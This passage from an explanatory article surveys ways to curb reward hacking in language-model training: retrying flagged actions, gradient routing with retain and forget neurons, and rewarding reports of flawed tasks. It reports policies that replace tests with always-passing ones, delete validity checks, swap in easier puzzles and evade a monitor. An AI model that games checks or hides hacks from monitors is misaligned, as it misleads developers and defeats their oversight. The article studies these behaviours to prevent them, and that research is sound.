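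*A quick list of reward hacking interventions* (2025) suggests another way to preserve the evidence. When the monitor flags an action, the developer asks the policy to try again and trains it only on the second attempt. Because training doesn't reward the policy for avoiding detection on the first attempt, the monitor should continue to flag misbehaviour at the original rate.

### Gradient routing

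Gradient routing uses the monitor to decide which parameters a rollout changes, and leaves the reward alone. In the version that Ward and colleagues tested, the developer freezes the original model and adds two sets of neurons to each layer, called "retain" and "forget". Each training step then works as follows:

1. The policy attempts the task with both sets switched on.
2. If the monitor flags the rollout, the update changes only the forget set, at double strength.
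3. If it doesn't, the update changes both sets.
4. The retain set also trains on its own in a separate environment without exploits, so that it can work alone.

After training, the developer deletes the forget set, which ideally also removes the hacking. A rollout that evades the monitor gains no extra reward, so the model has no direct incentive to conceal its hacking.

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B and the arithmetic puzzles from *Countdown-Code*. The policy could replace the test with one that always passes, remove the check that each number appears only once, or substitute an easier puzzle. The monitor detected only the first exploit, so the other two represent exploits that nobody foresaw.

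With a penalty, the policy stopped replacing the test but learned to remove the check in about 26% of rollouts. A developer who relied on the monitor would have seen no hacking. With gradient routing, the policy replaced the test in up to 38% of rollouts during training, but after the researchers deleted the forget set, hacking of every kind fell almost to zero. The remaining model's solve rate on the puzzles was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. Without routing, deleting one set of neurons still left a hacking rate of about 22%, so the deletion alone doesn't explain the result.

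The other exploits never became common, partly because nothing discouraged the policy from using the first. It was already earning full reward by replacing the test, so other exploits offered little advantage. The policy's reliance on one exploit would not protect an environment where the monitor detects none of the exploits the policy finds.

Routing can also fail if what the forget set learns about known hacks doesn't carry over to unknown ones, or if nearly every rollout is a hack, which leaves few legitimate solutions to reinforce. Some useful skills may also end up in the forget set and be lost when it is removed. Ward and colleagues chose environments in which penalties fail, and used simple monitors with known blind spots. Their results therefore show that detecting one exploit can be enough to remove others, but not how often this would happen in a large training run.

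### Paying the policy to report a flaw

Some models in *ImpossibleBench* cheated less when they could report a bad task, but in training such reports would have to earn reward. An untested proposal is to reward a confirmed report more than passing the task, for example with 1.1 instead of 1.

To separate real reports from excuses, the proposal requires the policy to explain the exploit and supply two nearly identical wrong answers, only one of which uses it. For the sorting task, neither function would sort, but one would contain an extra line that replaces the test runner. If only that one passes, the exploit is real. Several model judges would then review the report, and a person would confirm it before the developer repaired the task.

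If a rejected report earned nothing, reporting would earn more than a hack that was sure to succeed only if the report had more than a 1/1.1, or 91%, chance of being accepted. The proposal softens this by letting the policy retry the task after an occasional mistaken report, with closer scrutiny of any hack it described. It also mixes in tasks with planted exploits, where cheating brings a severe penalty, and secure tasks, where a report counts as a false alarm.

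Nobody would have to foresee the exploit, and each confirmed report would lead to a repair. But the judges would become another grader that a policy could learn to fool, and the training would reward skill at finding exploits. The scheme also works only if the policy detects the flaw. A function that sorts numbers as text and passes five weak tests would earn full reward, and the policy might have no evidence of a flaw to report.
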